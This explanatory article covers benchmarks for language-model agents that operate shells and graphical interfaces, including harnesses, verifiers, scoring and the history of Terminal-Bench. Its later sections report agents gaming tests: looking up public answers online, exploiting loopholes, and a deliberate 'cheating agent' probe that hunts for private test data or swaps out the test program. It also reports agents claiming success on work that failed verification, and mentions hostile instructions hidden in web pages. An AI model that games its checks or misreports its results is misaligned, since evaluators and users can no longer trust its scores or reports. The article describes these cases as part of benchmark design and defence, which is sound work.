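# Benchmarks and forecasts for language-model agents that operate command lines and computer interfaces

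## What it means for a language model to operate a computer

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text (and usually images) and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or press a button. A language-model agent is a language model placed in a loop in which it observes a computer, chooses an action and sees the result. People now use such agents to install software, edit spreadsheets and fill in web forms. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, gives the example of a phone user who tells an agent to propose some meeting dates by email; the agent then operates the phone through simulated touches. Under the survey's definition, the agent must carry out the task itself, which it can do by writing a script that drives the email program, so a chatbot that only explains how to send the email does not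 count.

Researchers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Developers use the scores to compare agents, and forecasters use them to estimate when agents will be able to do the work that people now do at a computer.

### The command line and the graphical interface

A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons and menus that people operate with a mouse and keyboard. A command line is a text interface in which the user types a command, presses Enter and reads the output. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes some terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The terminal is where the user types commands and reads output, the shell is the program that interprets the commands, and a command-line tool is a program that the user starts through the shell.

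Installing an add-on shows the difference. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a task from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in which the user wants an extension for the code editor VS Code and already has the extension's file on the machine. On the command line the whole job is one line:

`code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`

The first word is the program's name, the second is the operation, and the rest is the file's location. The shell runs the line and prints a short message about the result. To install the same extension through the graphical interface, the user opens the editor, clicks the extensions icon, opens a small menu, chooses the option to install from a file, finds the file in a dialog box and confirms. Each click has to land on the right spot, and the user can tell that it worked from a change in the picture on the screen.

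The command line and the screen differ more for a language model than for a person. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark launched in May 2025, pointed out that terminals are text and that language models work best with text. A command also returns an exit code, a number that by convention is zero if the command succeeded, while a screenshot has no equivalent. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes screen feedback as richer and shell feedback as cleaner, but adds that shell commands have larger effects and are harder to undo. For example, one mistyped delete command can remove a whole folder without moving it to a recycle bin.

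Agents need the mouse mainly because many programs, including design tools and the old business systems that large organisations still run, lack a complete set of commands. An agent that can read a screen and click can in principle use any of them. In this field, "computer use" usually means operating software through its graphical interface, though developers often let agents run shell commands as well.

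### The agent loop

The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* illustrates the loop with the request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The developer's software sends the model this request and a list of permitted actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. After receiving a screenshot, the model outputs a request to click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down to open the web browser. The software performs the click and returns a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which is ten by default in Anthropic's sample code.

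A shell agent follows the same loop, but with text instead of pictures. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), the model outputs one command per turn. The surrounding software runs it and returns the printed output, along with whether the command succeeded. This repeats until the model outputs "done". The shell session stays open throughout, and any folder the agent creates or damage it does carries over to the next turn.

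*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* reduces the loop for both kinds of agent to two rules. With words in place of most of the symbols, they are

$$\text{new state} = T(\text{old state},\ \text{action})$$

$$\text{next action} \sim \pi(\text{context},\ \text{feedback})$$

The state is the condition of the whole computer at a given step. The function $T$ represents how the computer responds to an action, producing a new state. The model, $\pi$, then picks its next action based on the context so far and the latest feedback. The model receives only feedback, never the state itself. For example, a screenshot of a spreadsheet leaves out the rows below the edge of the window. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

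### The model and the harness

The harness is everything in the loop apart from the model and the computer. This software gives the model its instructions, tools and observations, and carries out the model's actions. Some developers call it a scaffold. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide compares it to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

The harness also controls what the model sees. Suppose a screen is 2,000 pixels wide and the harness shrinks each screenshot to 1,000 pixels to save money. The model finds the right button and outputs a click 400 pixels from the left edge. On the real screen that button is at 800, so the harness has to double the number before it clicks. If the programmer forgot that step, the agent will miss nearly every button, however good the model is. Less drastic design choices also matter. OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at full resolution because this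 makes clicks more accurate, and describes an alternative harness in which the model writes short scripts instead of asking for clicks one at a time.

A benchmark score therefore belongs to a pairing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the point directly: anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together. Two laboratories can test the same model on the same tasks and publish different numbers without either having made a mistake. (Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for separate software that sets up the tasks, records the attempts and grades them.)

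### How a benchmark run works

Each attempt begins on a fresh machine, almost always a virtual machine or a container rather than a physical computer. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system, running inside a real computer. A container isolates a set of files and running programs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so it uses fewer resources. Desktop benchmarks tend to use virtual machines, and command-line benchmarks tend to use containers. Evaluators create the virtual machine or container from a stored template and discard it after the attempt. This gives every agent identical starting files and ensures that an agent that erases the wrong folder damages only a disposable copy.

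The agent then receives its instruction and the loop starts, with a limit on time or steps. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports typical time limits for command-line tasks, with 3,600 seconds for the agent on each task and 600 seconds for the tests that follow. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks are much longer than those of the original OSWorld, instead uses limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. An agent that needs 200 steps to finish a task fails it under the lowest limit and passes under the other two, so a score is hard to interpret without its limit.

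Evaluators also need a rule for runs that crash. If an agent attempts ten tasks, solves six and crashes on two, its score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* counts crashes as failures. This is stricter and usually more informative, because a crash also leaves the user's task undone.

Once the agent stops, a program called the verifier inspects the computer to check whether the agent did the task. The agent's own report of success is not enough. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the VS Code task, a verifier could list the editor's installed extensions and look for the right name.

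This final-state checking lets the agent choose how to do the task. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 440 desktop tasks to compare agents that could only use the screen with agents that could only use prepared commands. Each task had the same goal, starting state and verifier for both. Checking the sequence of clicks would have made this comparison impossible. However, a verifier covers only what its programmer thought to examine. If the agent installs the extension but also deletes the user's settings, a verifier that checks only the list of extensions will still pass it.

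An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so careful evaluators have it attempt each task several times. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and its full record, including every action and reply, a transcript.

### Success rate and partial score

The success rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes in full. Zhou and colleagues call it the full pass rate, and other authors write of binary completion or task resolution, but the quantity is the same. The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfies, whether or not it finishes. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives both as formulas. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, between 0 and 1, and there are $N$ tasks of equal weight, then

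$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{success} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

where the last term is 1 for a task with full credit and 0 for any other. Two invented agents on five tasks show how far apart the measures can be:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60% | 60% |
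| Agent B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20% | 90% |

*OSWorld 2.0* adopted partial scores because pass/fail marking is too coarse for long tasks. Under pass/fail marking, an agent that did most of the work but skipped a final check gets the same zero as one that did nothing. Partial scores help show whether agents are improving, but they are less useful for judging whether a person could hand the work over. If an agent gets every amount on an expense claim right but never submits it, the claim is worth nothing to the employee, yet the credit it earns depends on how the benchmark's designers divided the task into checkpoints. Sager and colleagues recommend the success rate as the standard measure for comparing agents.

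### Human baseline and saturation

A human baseline is the success rate or completion time of people given the same tasks. In the original OSWorld, people completed 72% of tasks. Epoch AI notes that these testers were college students, some of whom were probably learning unfamiliar programs, and attributes their failures to ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. An agent that scores 75% on that benchmark has done better than those students did under those conditions, but the score doesn't show that it can match an accountant at spreadsheet work.

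A benchmark can still separate agents after some of them pass the human baseline. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point at which the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If three agents score 90%, 80% and 70% against a human baseline of 72%, the test still separates them. If the five best agents all score between 30% and 32%, the test doesn't separate them, but there is plenty of room for higher scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation.

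They also propose an index of saturation. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1 - s_5$, with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap is small relative to the noise. The term $n_{\text{eff}}$ is an adjusted number of tasks, by default the square root of the real number, which stops very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. For a benchmark with 400 tasks, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, the adjusted number is 20, the uncertainty is about 7.8 percentage points, and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of tasks, the uncertainty falls to 1.7 points and the index to 0.05, which counts as low. In the paper's own checks, changing the adjustment barely altered the ranking of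 benchmarks by saturation, but fewer than a quarter of them stayed in the same class, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for judging whether one is saturated.

A saturated benchmark also shows only that models can do the kinds of tasks it contains. Epoch AI concluded that near-perfect scores on OSWorld would mean that models can do simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source programs on Linux. Most of these tasks take a person a few minutes, so a different test is needed for work that takes several hours.

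### Operation as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the skill whose weakness currently limits what an agent can accomplish. Suppose an agent filing an expense claim must work out what the claim should contain and then enter it in the company's software. It gets the first part right 95% of the time and the second 50%. If the errors are unrelated, it completes 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5% of claims. Flawless reasoning would raise that only to 50%, while entering claims correctly 95% of the time would raise it to about 90%.

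Agents have shown this imbalance in practice. In the AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own Linux computers and open-ended goals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as though it was trapped and published a plea for help. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, it was misclicking. Yu Su's *Computer Use* (2025) described the wider pattern as a modern version of Moravec's paradox, the old observation that computers master checkers more easily than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. By then, models were achieving gold-medal scores in mathematics but struggling with ordinary software. Su's explanation was that mathematics and code follow formal rules, whereas every website and application has its own names, layout and order of steps, and the screen shows only part of the underlying logic. In January 2026 METR, an organisation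 that measures AI capabilities, still described the tasks that agents could manage visually on a computer as 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could manage in software and mathematics.

Forecasters care about computer use because agents that operate software poorly may have abilities they cannot yet apply. If agents can reason through office work but cannot use the software it requires, better computer use alone could soon make them useful for many jobs. Epoch AI explained its review of OSWorld by saying that AI systems will have to use computers to become "digital coworkers", and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave computer use its own heading in an essay on AI timelines.

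When the limit will lift depends on what counts as lifting it. Su estimated that many unsupervised uses need an agent to complete about 95% of tasks from start to finish. An agent at that level, given twenty tasks a day, would still fail one a day on average. That may be acceptable for sorting files but not for paying invoices, so two forecasters who agree about the trend in scores can reasonably predict different years.

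## Turning an instruction into shell commands or mouse clicks

An instruction such as "show me my five largest files" describes a result but not the steps to reach it. The agent has to translate it into steps the computer accepts, either commands typed into a shell or clicks and key presses. This work differs a good deal between the shell and the screen.

### From one sentence to one command

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *NL2Bash*, treated the shell as a foreign language and used machine-translation models to turn English into Bash, the most popular shell on Unix-like systems. Ten freelancers collected one-line commands from forums, tutorials and course materials and matched each with an English sentence. After filtering, 9,305 pairs remained. They covered 102 utilities, the small programs such as `find` and `grep` that do the work. For a request to display the five largest files in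 a folder and its subfolders, one of the collected commands is

`du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5`

Here, `du` lists sizes, `sort` puts the largest first, and `head` keeps the first five lines. The vertical bars pass each program's output to the next.

Many different commands can do the same job, so the researchers could not just compare a system's output with a stored answer. Instead, three freelancers read each command and voted on whether it was right. The best system's first guess was fully correct for 36% of the test sentences and had the right structure, ignoring details such as file names, for 49%. Nobody ran the commands, and reading alone can miss mistakes. For example, the command above counts folders as well as files, which anyone who ran it would notice because the first line it prints is always the total for the current folder.

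*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) adapted 200 of these commands into tasks that a model could attempt inside a container. The harness ran each of the model's commands and returned the output. A grader then compared the changed files and the final output with those of a reference command. GPT-4 solved 34.0% of the tasks in one turn and 48.5% in up to ten turns.

That gain probably overstates the model's ability, because the harness ended a run as soon as the grader awarded full marks, so the model never had to recognise that it had finished. GPT-3.5 scored 46.5% under this arrangement but only 20.5% with ReAct, a prompting method that left the model to decide when to stop. The prompts differed in other ways too, and ReAct did better on a set of database tasks, so the stopping rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Extra turns helped less and less, and late in a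 run models often repeated commands they had already tried.

### How agents now use the shell

Today's agents follow the same loop, but they write whole scripts as well as single commands. An agent typically lists the files, opens the relevant one, makes a change, reads the output and revises. Error messages help because they often identify the fault. If a Python script stops with "No module named 'openpyxl'", the agent can install openpyxl, a package for reading and writing Excel files, and run the script again. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl to organise contact details in a spreadsheet, and found that some models downloaded such packages even when their harness included no tool for running code.

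The absence of an error is harder for an agent to interpret than an error, because a script that fills the wrong column still exits with code zero. A careful agent therefore reads the changed file before it stops.

### What an agent sees on a screen

A model can use screenshots to operate any program with a window, but it has to work out which pixels form a button.

The accessibility tree is a text alternative that lists the elements in a window with their types and labels, such as a button labelled "Save". Applications supply it for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. Web pages also have their own structure in HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. A sample browser tool from OpenAI reduces a page to its text and a short list of elements, each with a reference. The model can then ask to click the element `save` without giving coordinates.

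These text formats vary in quality. Sager and colleagues describe HTML as fairly consistent but wordy, so harnesses usually prune it. The Windows equivalent is often incomplete, partly because older programs provide poor descriptions of their controls. Of the 87 agents in the survey, 35 used text alone. By 2024, however, screenshots had become the most common input.

The survey recommends screenshots for general-purpose agents. Its evidence includes Mind2Web, a benchmark built on real websites, where text-based agents scored below 10% and agents using images reached 38%. Those agents also ran on different models, so the input format may explain only part of the gap. Newer results support the recommendation more directly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on a corrected version of OSWorld, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without an accessibility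 tree or code execution. A strong model can therefore usually complete short desktop tasks using only screenshots.

### Grounding: from an intention to a pixel

Grounding is the step that turns a chosen action, such as clicking the Save button, into a location on the screen. If the harness has an accessibility tree that includes positions, it can look up the button's position there. With only a screenshot, the model must produce the coordinates itself. Some models pick a square on a coarse grid, others predict a continuous value for each coordinate, and language models can write the coordinates as text. Sager and colleagues found no method that was clearly best.

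Small targets leave little room for error. If the rows of a spreadsheet are 20 pixels tall, a click 11 pixels below the middle of a cell selects the cell underneath, and whatever the agent types next goes into the wrong place. Agents can sometimes avoid this problem by using the keyboard. In a spreadsheet program, the agent can click once in the Name Box, a fairly large target above the grid, and enter `B1:E30` to select the whole range.

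The model must also express the action in a form that the harness can carry out. In OSWorld, it writes Python code that calls pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard:

```python
pyautogui.click(640, 312)
pyautogui.write("=G1")
pyautogui.press("enter")
```

These lines click a point on the screen, type a short formula and press Enter. Other harnesses accept the same information as structured requests.

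### Several actions in one turn

Newer harnesses let the model request several actions before it receives another screenshot. In an example from OpenAI, the model returns an ordered list of two actions, clicking a search field and typing "penguin", and receives one screenshot after both. Microsoft's *Computerverwendung in Azure OpenAI (klassisch)* marks this batched list as a change in its sample code for GPT-5.4. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write scripts instead, so that one turn can also include loops and conditions.

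Batching saves time because calling the model usually takes longer than carrying out an action. Suppose each call takes 5 seconds and each action takes half a second. Twelve actions requested one at a time take 12 × 5.5 = 66 seconds. Requested in three groups of four, they take 3 × 5 + 12 × 0.5 = 21 seconds.

The price is that only the first action in each group rests on a fresh screenshot. If a dialog box opens after the second action, the third and fourth go to the wrong window. Even single actions carry some of this risk. Sager and colleagues note that most research assumes the screen stays still between actions, whereas a real desktop can change when an email arrives. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, add that the model's computation, the drawing of the window and the capture of the screenshot do not run in step, so a picture may already be out of date when the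 model receives it. A click based on such a picture is a stale click, and it lands on whatever now occupies that spot. (Slow agents have further troubles, such as missing a message that disappears by itself.)

To avoid misclicks when a control has moved, OpenAI's sample code looks up the control's current position just before clicking and cancels the click if the chosen point no longer falls inside it. OpenAI also advises taking a new screenshot after each short group of actions.

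A new screenshot helps only if the model reads it correctly. Pillai and colleagues showed models pairs of screenshots, taken before and after a single action, and asked what the action had been. The best scores, out of 1, were 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. When asked to put three screenshots from one recording in order, the best model was correct 65.1% of the time. Some important changes are barely visible. For example, a saved document and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar.

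### One spreadsheet task, done both ways

Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the agent must fill each blank cell in B1:E30 with the value of the cell above it, in a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc, a free counterpart to Excel. Row 1 has nothing above it, so only the 116 cells from B2 to E30 can be filled this way. Suppose the cells contain plain values, not formulas, and columns G to J are empty.

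Calc users can do this with a simple formula and a Paste Special option that skips empty cells, the method behind both the tutorial *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below* (2023) and an answer in the forum thread *Does Calc has such special option as there is in Excel*. For this sheet, the agent could proceed as follows:

1. Click G2, type `=G1` and press Enter. G2 now repeats the cell above it.
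2. Select G2 again and drag the small square at its lower-right corner down to row 30, then across to column J. Every cell in the block now repeats the one above it.
3. Copy B1:E30, click G1 and open Paste Special. Tick the option to skip empty cells and confirm. The original values replace most of the formulas. Where the original was blank, the formula survives and shows the value from above.
4. Copy G1:J30, click B1 and use Paste Special again, this time pasting only the values.
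5. Clear G1:J30 and save.

The drag in step 2 starts on a square only a few pixels wide. By default, Calc also shows a confirmation dialog box before pasting over filled cells, and it may show another about the file format when the agent saves. If an agent batched all its clicks without allowing for these dialog boxes, some clicks would go to a dialog box instead of their intended target.

On the shell route, the agent first has to find out which file is open, because the instruction does not name it. A screenshot of the title bar or a list of running programs can supply the name. If the file is `sales.xlsx`, this script does the rest:

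```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

path = "/home/user/sales.xlsx"
book = load_workbook(path)
sheet = book.active

for row in sheet["B2:E30"]:
    for cell in row:
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(cell.row - 1, cell.column).value

book.save(path)
```

The script works from top to bottom, so if two blanks sit one above the other, it fills the second with the value it has just put in the first. It needs no grounding and would handle 100,000 cells in the same way. However, it skips any cell that contains a single space, even though that cell looks blank on the screen.

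The greater danger is that the script damages the rest of the file. Openpyxl does not preserve everything in an Excel file, and drawn shapes disappear when it saves over the original. Calc also still has the old version open, so if the agent later presses Ctrl+S in that window, it can overwrite the script's changes. The script also misses any edits that the user had not saved, because they were not in the file it read.

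A macro runs inside the spreadsheet program, so it avoids the problem of two versions, but it can cause other problems. Urtis's *Fill a Value Down into Blank Cells in a Column* gives a short Excel macro that puts a formula in each blank cell and then converts the whole column to values. This would also replace any existing formulas in the column with fixed values. The macro also suppresses error messages, so an agent would lose the feedback that makes the shell convenient.

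### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

Zhou and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether shell commands or mouse clicks work better in general. Their 440 tasks cover 18 applications and come mostly from an existing desktop benchmark. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, then removed tasks that made sense for only one interface.

Screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. Command-line agents had to use CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop applications as sets of commands. They could use the shell to find those commands and inspect files, but not to edit files directly, so the rules would have forbidden the openpyxl script above. The study therefore compares clicking with one set of prepared commands, and provides little evidence about agents that can write any script.

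The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, taking an average of 456 seconds each. The best command agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 48.2% in an average of 188 seconds. The gap in completion rates was wider when the same model used both interfaces. GPT-5.4 completed 24.3% with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% with the screen and 24.3% with commands, although the harness changed along with the interface.

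Missing commands explain much of the difference. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' checkpoints. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands to cover every checkpoint, GPT-5.5 rose to 69.3%. They had used the verifiers to decide what to repair, so this is closer to an upper bound than to a score that a user could expect. The results also varied greatly by type of work:

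| Type of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Results for the smaller categories warrant caution. The percentages imply 36 spreadsheet tasks, so the apparent decline after the repair is a difference of two tasks. The web category has only 17 tasks.

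Many visual design tasks involve diagrams, which a program stores as lists of shapes and connections, so commands can suit them better than the mouse. Every command agent built a four-page diagram, but every screen agent ran out of steps before finishing it. The menus worked better in the audio editor Audacity, where they made it easy to add four chapter labels and the prepared commands did not do it reliably.

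Step-by-step instructions that named the menus and buttons raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though they cut its average time from 397 to 315 seconds. Lack of directions was therefore not the main reason screen agents failed. Even with the instructions, GPT-5.4 had to find each control and keep track of a long sequence of steps.

At least one verifier seems to have favoured agents that use the graphical interface. A task in the design program FreeCAD asked for a sphere with the label "Planet". The command-line agent created a sphere with that label, but also gave it the internal name "Planet". The verifier checked for the internal name "Sphere", which FreeCAD assigns automatically when someone uses the menus, so the agent failed even though the instruction had not mentioned internal names.

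### Interfaces built for agents

If the available commands matter this much, better commands should help even when the model stays the same. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested this with old versions of software. They gave agents 255 tasks in six applications and ran each task on four releases of the application, keeping the model, harness and verifier fixed. The agents worked through each application's software development kit (SDK), the set of functions it offers to programmers, and never saw a screen.

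Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so these figures are higher than ordinary success rates. An agent with an independent 40% chance on each attempt would score 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. The direction of the change is still informative because the same rule applied to every release. The difference could instead be due to the models having seen more text about some releases than others during training.

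From the records of these runs, Wu and colleagues identified three properties that make an interface easier for agents:

- **Discoverability** means that an agent can find the available operations and learn from their descriptions how to use them.
- **Granularity** concerns how closely the operations match what users want. To colour a map by national income in equal steps, an agent using an old QGIS release had to construct eleven ranges by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. A newer release has a single operation for this, and the same agent finished in 11.
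- **Observability** means that an agent can read back what it has changed. QGIS has a function for setting the angle of a symbol but no matching one for reading it.

Newer releases often improved on the first two but not on observability. In 581 runs, the agent reported success but the saved file failed verification. The agent had independently read the file back in 416 of those runs, so reading the result does not guarantee that the agent checks the right thing.

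They then built ANIS, a system that generates commands for agents from an installed application. It tries out each operation and keeps those whose effects are still there after it saves and reopens the file. It also adds commands for reading values back, and combines sequences that agents use often into single commands. On 368 tasks in eight applications, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored as follows, again with three attempts per task:

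| Interface | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own SDK | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, basic commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and developers usually pay by the token. The saving in tokens is more striking than the gain in tasks solved, which was uneven. In FreeCAD, ANIS scored 77.4% and the SDK scored 96.8%, partly because ANIS had failed to reproduce some operations that depend on other objects in the drawing. Telling agents not to use the reading commands cut the score for basic commands from 72.3% to 60.3%, which is good evidence that observability matters. CLI-Anything's low score again came almost entirely from missing commands.

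### Choosing an interface

The shell suits work on files in well-understood formats, especially when the same change applies many times. A person can read the script before it runs, and the agent can rerun it on a copy of the files if something goes wrong. Much everyday computer work can be done this way. Epoch AI counts almost half of OSWorld's tasks as needing little or no clicking.

Agents still need the screen for programs that lack adequate commands. Using it also triggers a program's own defaults and warnings, such as the automatic name in FreeCAD or the warning Calc shows before overwriting a cell. However, working through the screen takes longer and exposes the agent to whatever appears there. OpenAI tells developers to treat text in web pages and documents as untrusted, since it may contain instructions that the user never gave.

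Interfaces built for agents make the most sense for heavy use of one application. ANIS took between 17 and 36 hours to generate commands for each program. With combined commands, it used about 63,000 fewer tokens per task than the SDK. That saving is substantial for a company that runs thousands of tasks in the same software, but it hardly matters to someone who needs an unfamiliar program once.

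An agent that can use both shell commands and mouse clicks can combine them. For the spreadsheet, it could save and close the file in Calc, make a copy, run the script, and reopen the result to check that the charts and shapes are still there. Evaluators who want to know how well an agent will perform for users should allow this. Those who want to measure skill with the screen have to forbid scripts, as Zhou and colleagues did. The score may then understate what the model can do when it is free to choose its method.

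## Building and running a command-line benchmark

Terminal-Bench began in May 2025 as a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, and AI developers now often cite it when they release a model. Its tasks give an agent a shell inside a container and no graphical interface. The team published five versions in fifteen months and publicly explained most of the changes, so the benchmark's history shows how people build such a benchmark and why they have to keep repairing it.

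### The parts of a task

Each task is a folder of files. In the first release, Terminal-Bench used these main parts:

- The instruction, in `task.yaml`, sets out what the agent has to produce.
- The container recipe, in `Dockerfile`, determines which files and programs the agent finds when it starts. (Docker is a widely used program for creating containers.)
- The human-written solution, in `solution.sh`, is a series of commands that completes the task.
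- The tests, in `test_outputs.py`, are the verifier.

*Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from the independent evaluation company Vals AI, gives an example task in which the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The finished model must be smaller than 150 megabytes, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of reviews, and be saved at `/app/model.bin`. An agent must pass every test to get any credit, so one whose model reaches an accuracy of 0.61 scores zero even if the model meets the other requirements.

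Other tasks are hard because the instruction leaves something out. Epoch AI's description of Terminal-Bench reproduces one that asks for the position, width and height of two peaks in a light spectrum from a graphene sample. The data file uses wavelengths instead of the wavenumbers scientists would normally expect, and the instruction does not mention this. One agent looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers and got nonsensical results, including negative heights. It said it was checking these results, then accepted them.

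That agent was Terminus, which the team wrote as a neutral harness for comparing models. Its only tool is a terminal window that the model types into.

### Reviewing a task before release

More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0. Each task had to pass automatic checks and reviews by language-model judges and several people, some of them experts in the task's subject. Each task also went through three kinds of trial run.

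An "oracle" agent runs the human-written solution. If it fails, the container or the tests are faulty. A leading model then attempts the task normally. If it fails, reviewers can check whether the work was hard or the instruction was unclear. Finally, a cheating agent tries to pass the tests without doing the work. In the Yelp task, it might search the container for the private reviews and train on them. If the cheating agent succeeds, the task needs repair, because an ordinary agent might find the same loophole.

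These runs do not catch every fault. A senior reviewer from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, found more by running tasks in parallel and back to back. For example, a test that waits only two seconds for a database to start may pass on an idle machine but fail on a busy one.

### Five versions

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
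| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder and more carefully checked tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired |

Scores on the first version rose quickly. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Terminal-Bench on the Claude 4 Model Card*, reported a record of 43.2% for Claude 4 Opus four days after the launch. A month later, an agent from the company Warp reached 52%, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*.

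For version 2.0, the team wanted a benchmark on which leading models would initially score below 50% but a sufficiently capable agent could score nearly 100%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that the team dropped easy tasks and tasks that no longer worked reliably. One task had become unreliable because it involved downloading a YouTube video, and YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

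Version 2.0 still had many faults. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* sorts them into outside software that had changed since the release, limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and instructions that did not match the tests. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, counted 28 faulty tasks and released the repairs as version 2.1. (Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, has a dataset page that gives the number as 26.)

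The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 means an identical ranking. Either version would therefore have worked for choosing the best agent, but the choice of version would affect a forecast of when scores pass 80%. The effect also differed between models. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 67.4% on *Terminal-Bench 2.0* to 74.2% on 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 68.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 59.6% to 57.3%, probably by chance.

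By then version 2.1 was nearly saturated. The three best models scored between 85.8% and 87.6% in the last results before Vals AI stopped running it in October 2026.

### Separate containers and an open internet

In version 3.0, the agent works in one container and the verifier runs in another. When the agent stops, the harness copies the agent's finished files out of the first container, saves them and loads them into the second. This blocks many ways of cheating. For example, an agent that shared a container with the verifier could replace the testing program with one that always reports success. The saved files also let the team regrade old work after correcting a test.

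This arrangement suits tasks that end in a definite product, such as the database snapshots, mathematical proofs, music scores and engineering drawings in version 3.0. However, the verifier can inspect only what the harness copies, so it cannot detect damage the agent did elsewhere in its container.

Agents also have full access to the internet. Terminal-Bench argues that agents show their abilities best with all their usual tools, and people who do this work look things up too. Because the tasks are public, agents may find the answers online, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes agents on the 2.0 leaderboard that did. The team now requires a full record of every successful attempt and gives a score of zero to any in which the agent exploited a loophole.

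In version 3.0 the team also instructed agents not to search for solutions or hints to the specific task, and found this "surprisingly effective". The team still removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

Public tasks can also end up in models' training data. The task files therefore contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to filter the files out. This works only if developers run the search and nobody has copied the task without the string.

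### Setting limits on time and memory

Evaluators must decide how much processor power, memory and time each container gets. If a container gets too little, agents fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. Suppose compiling a program in four parallel jobs needs 5 gigabytes of memory and the container allows 4. The operating system will stop the compilation, while an agent that happens to compile one file at a time will pass.

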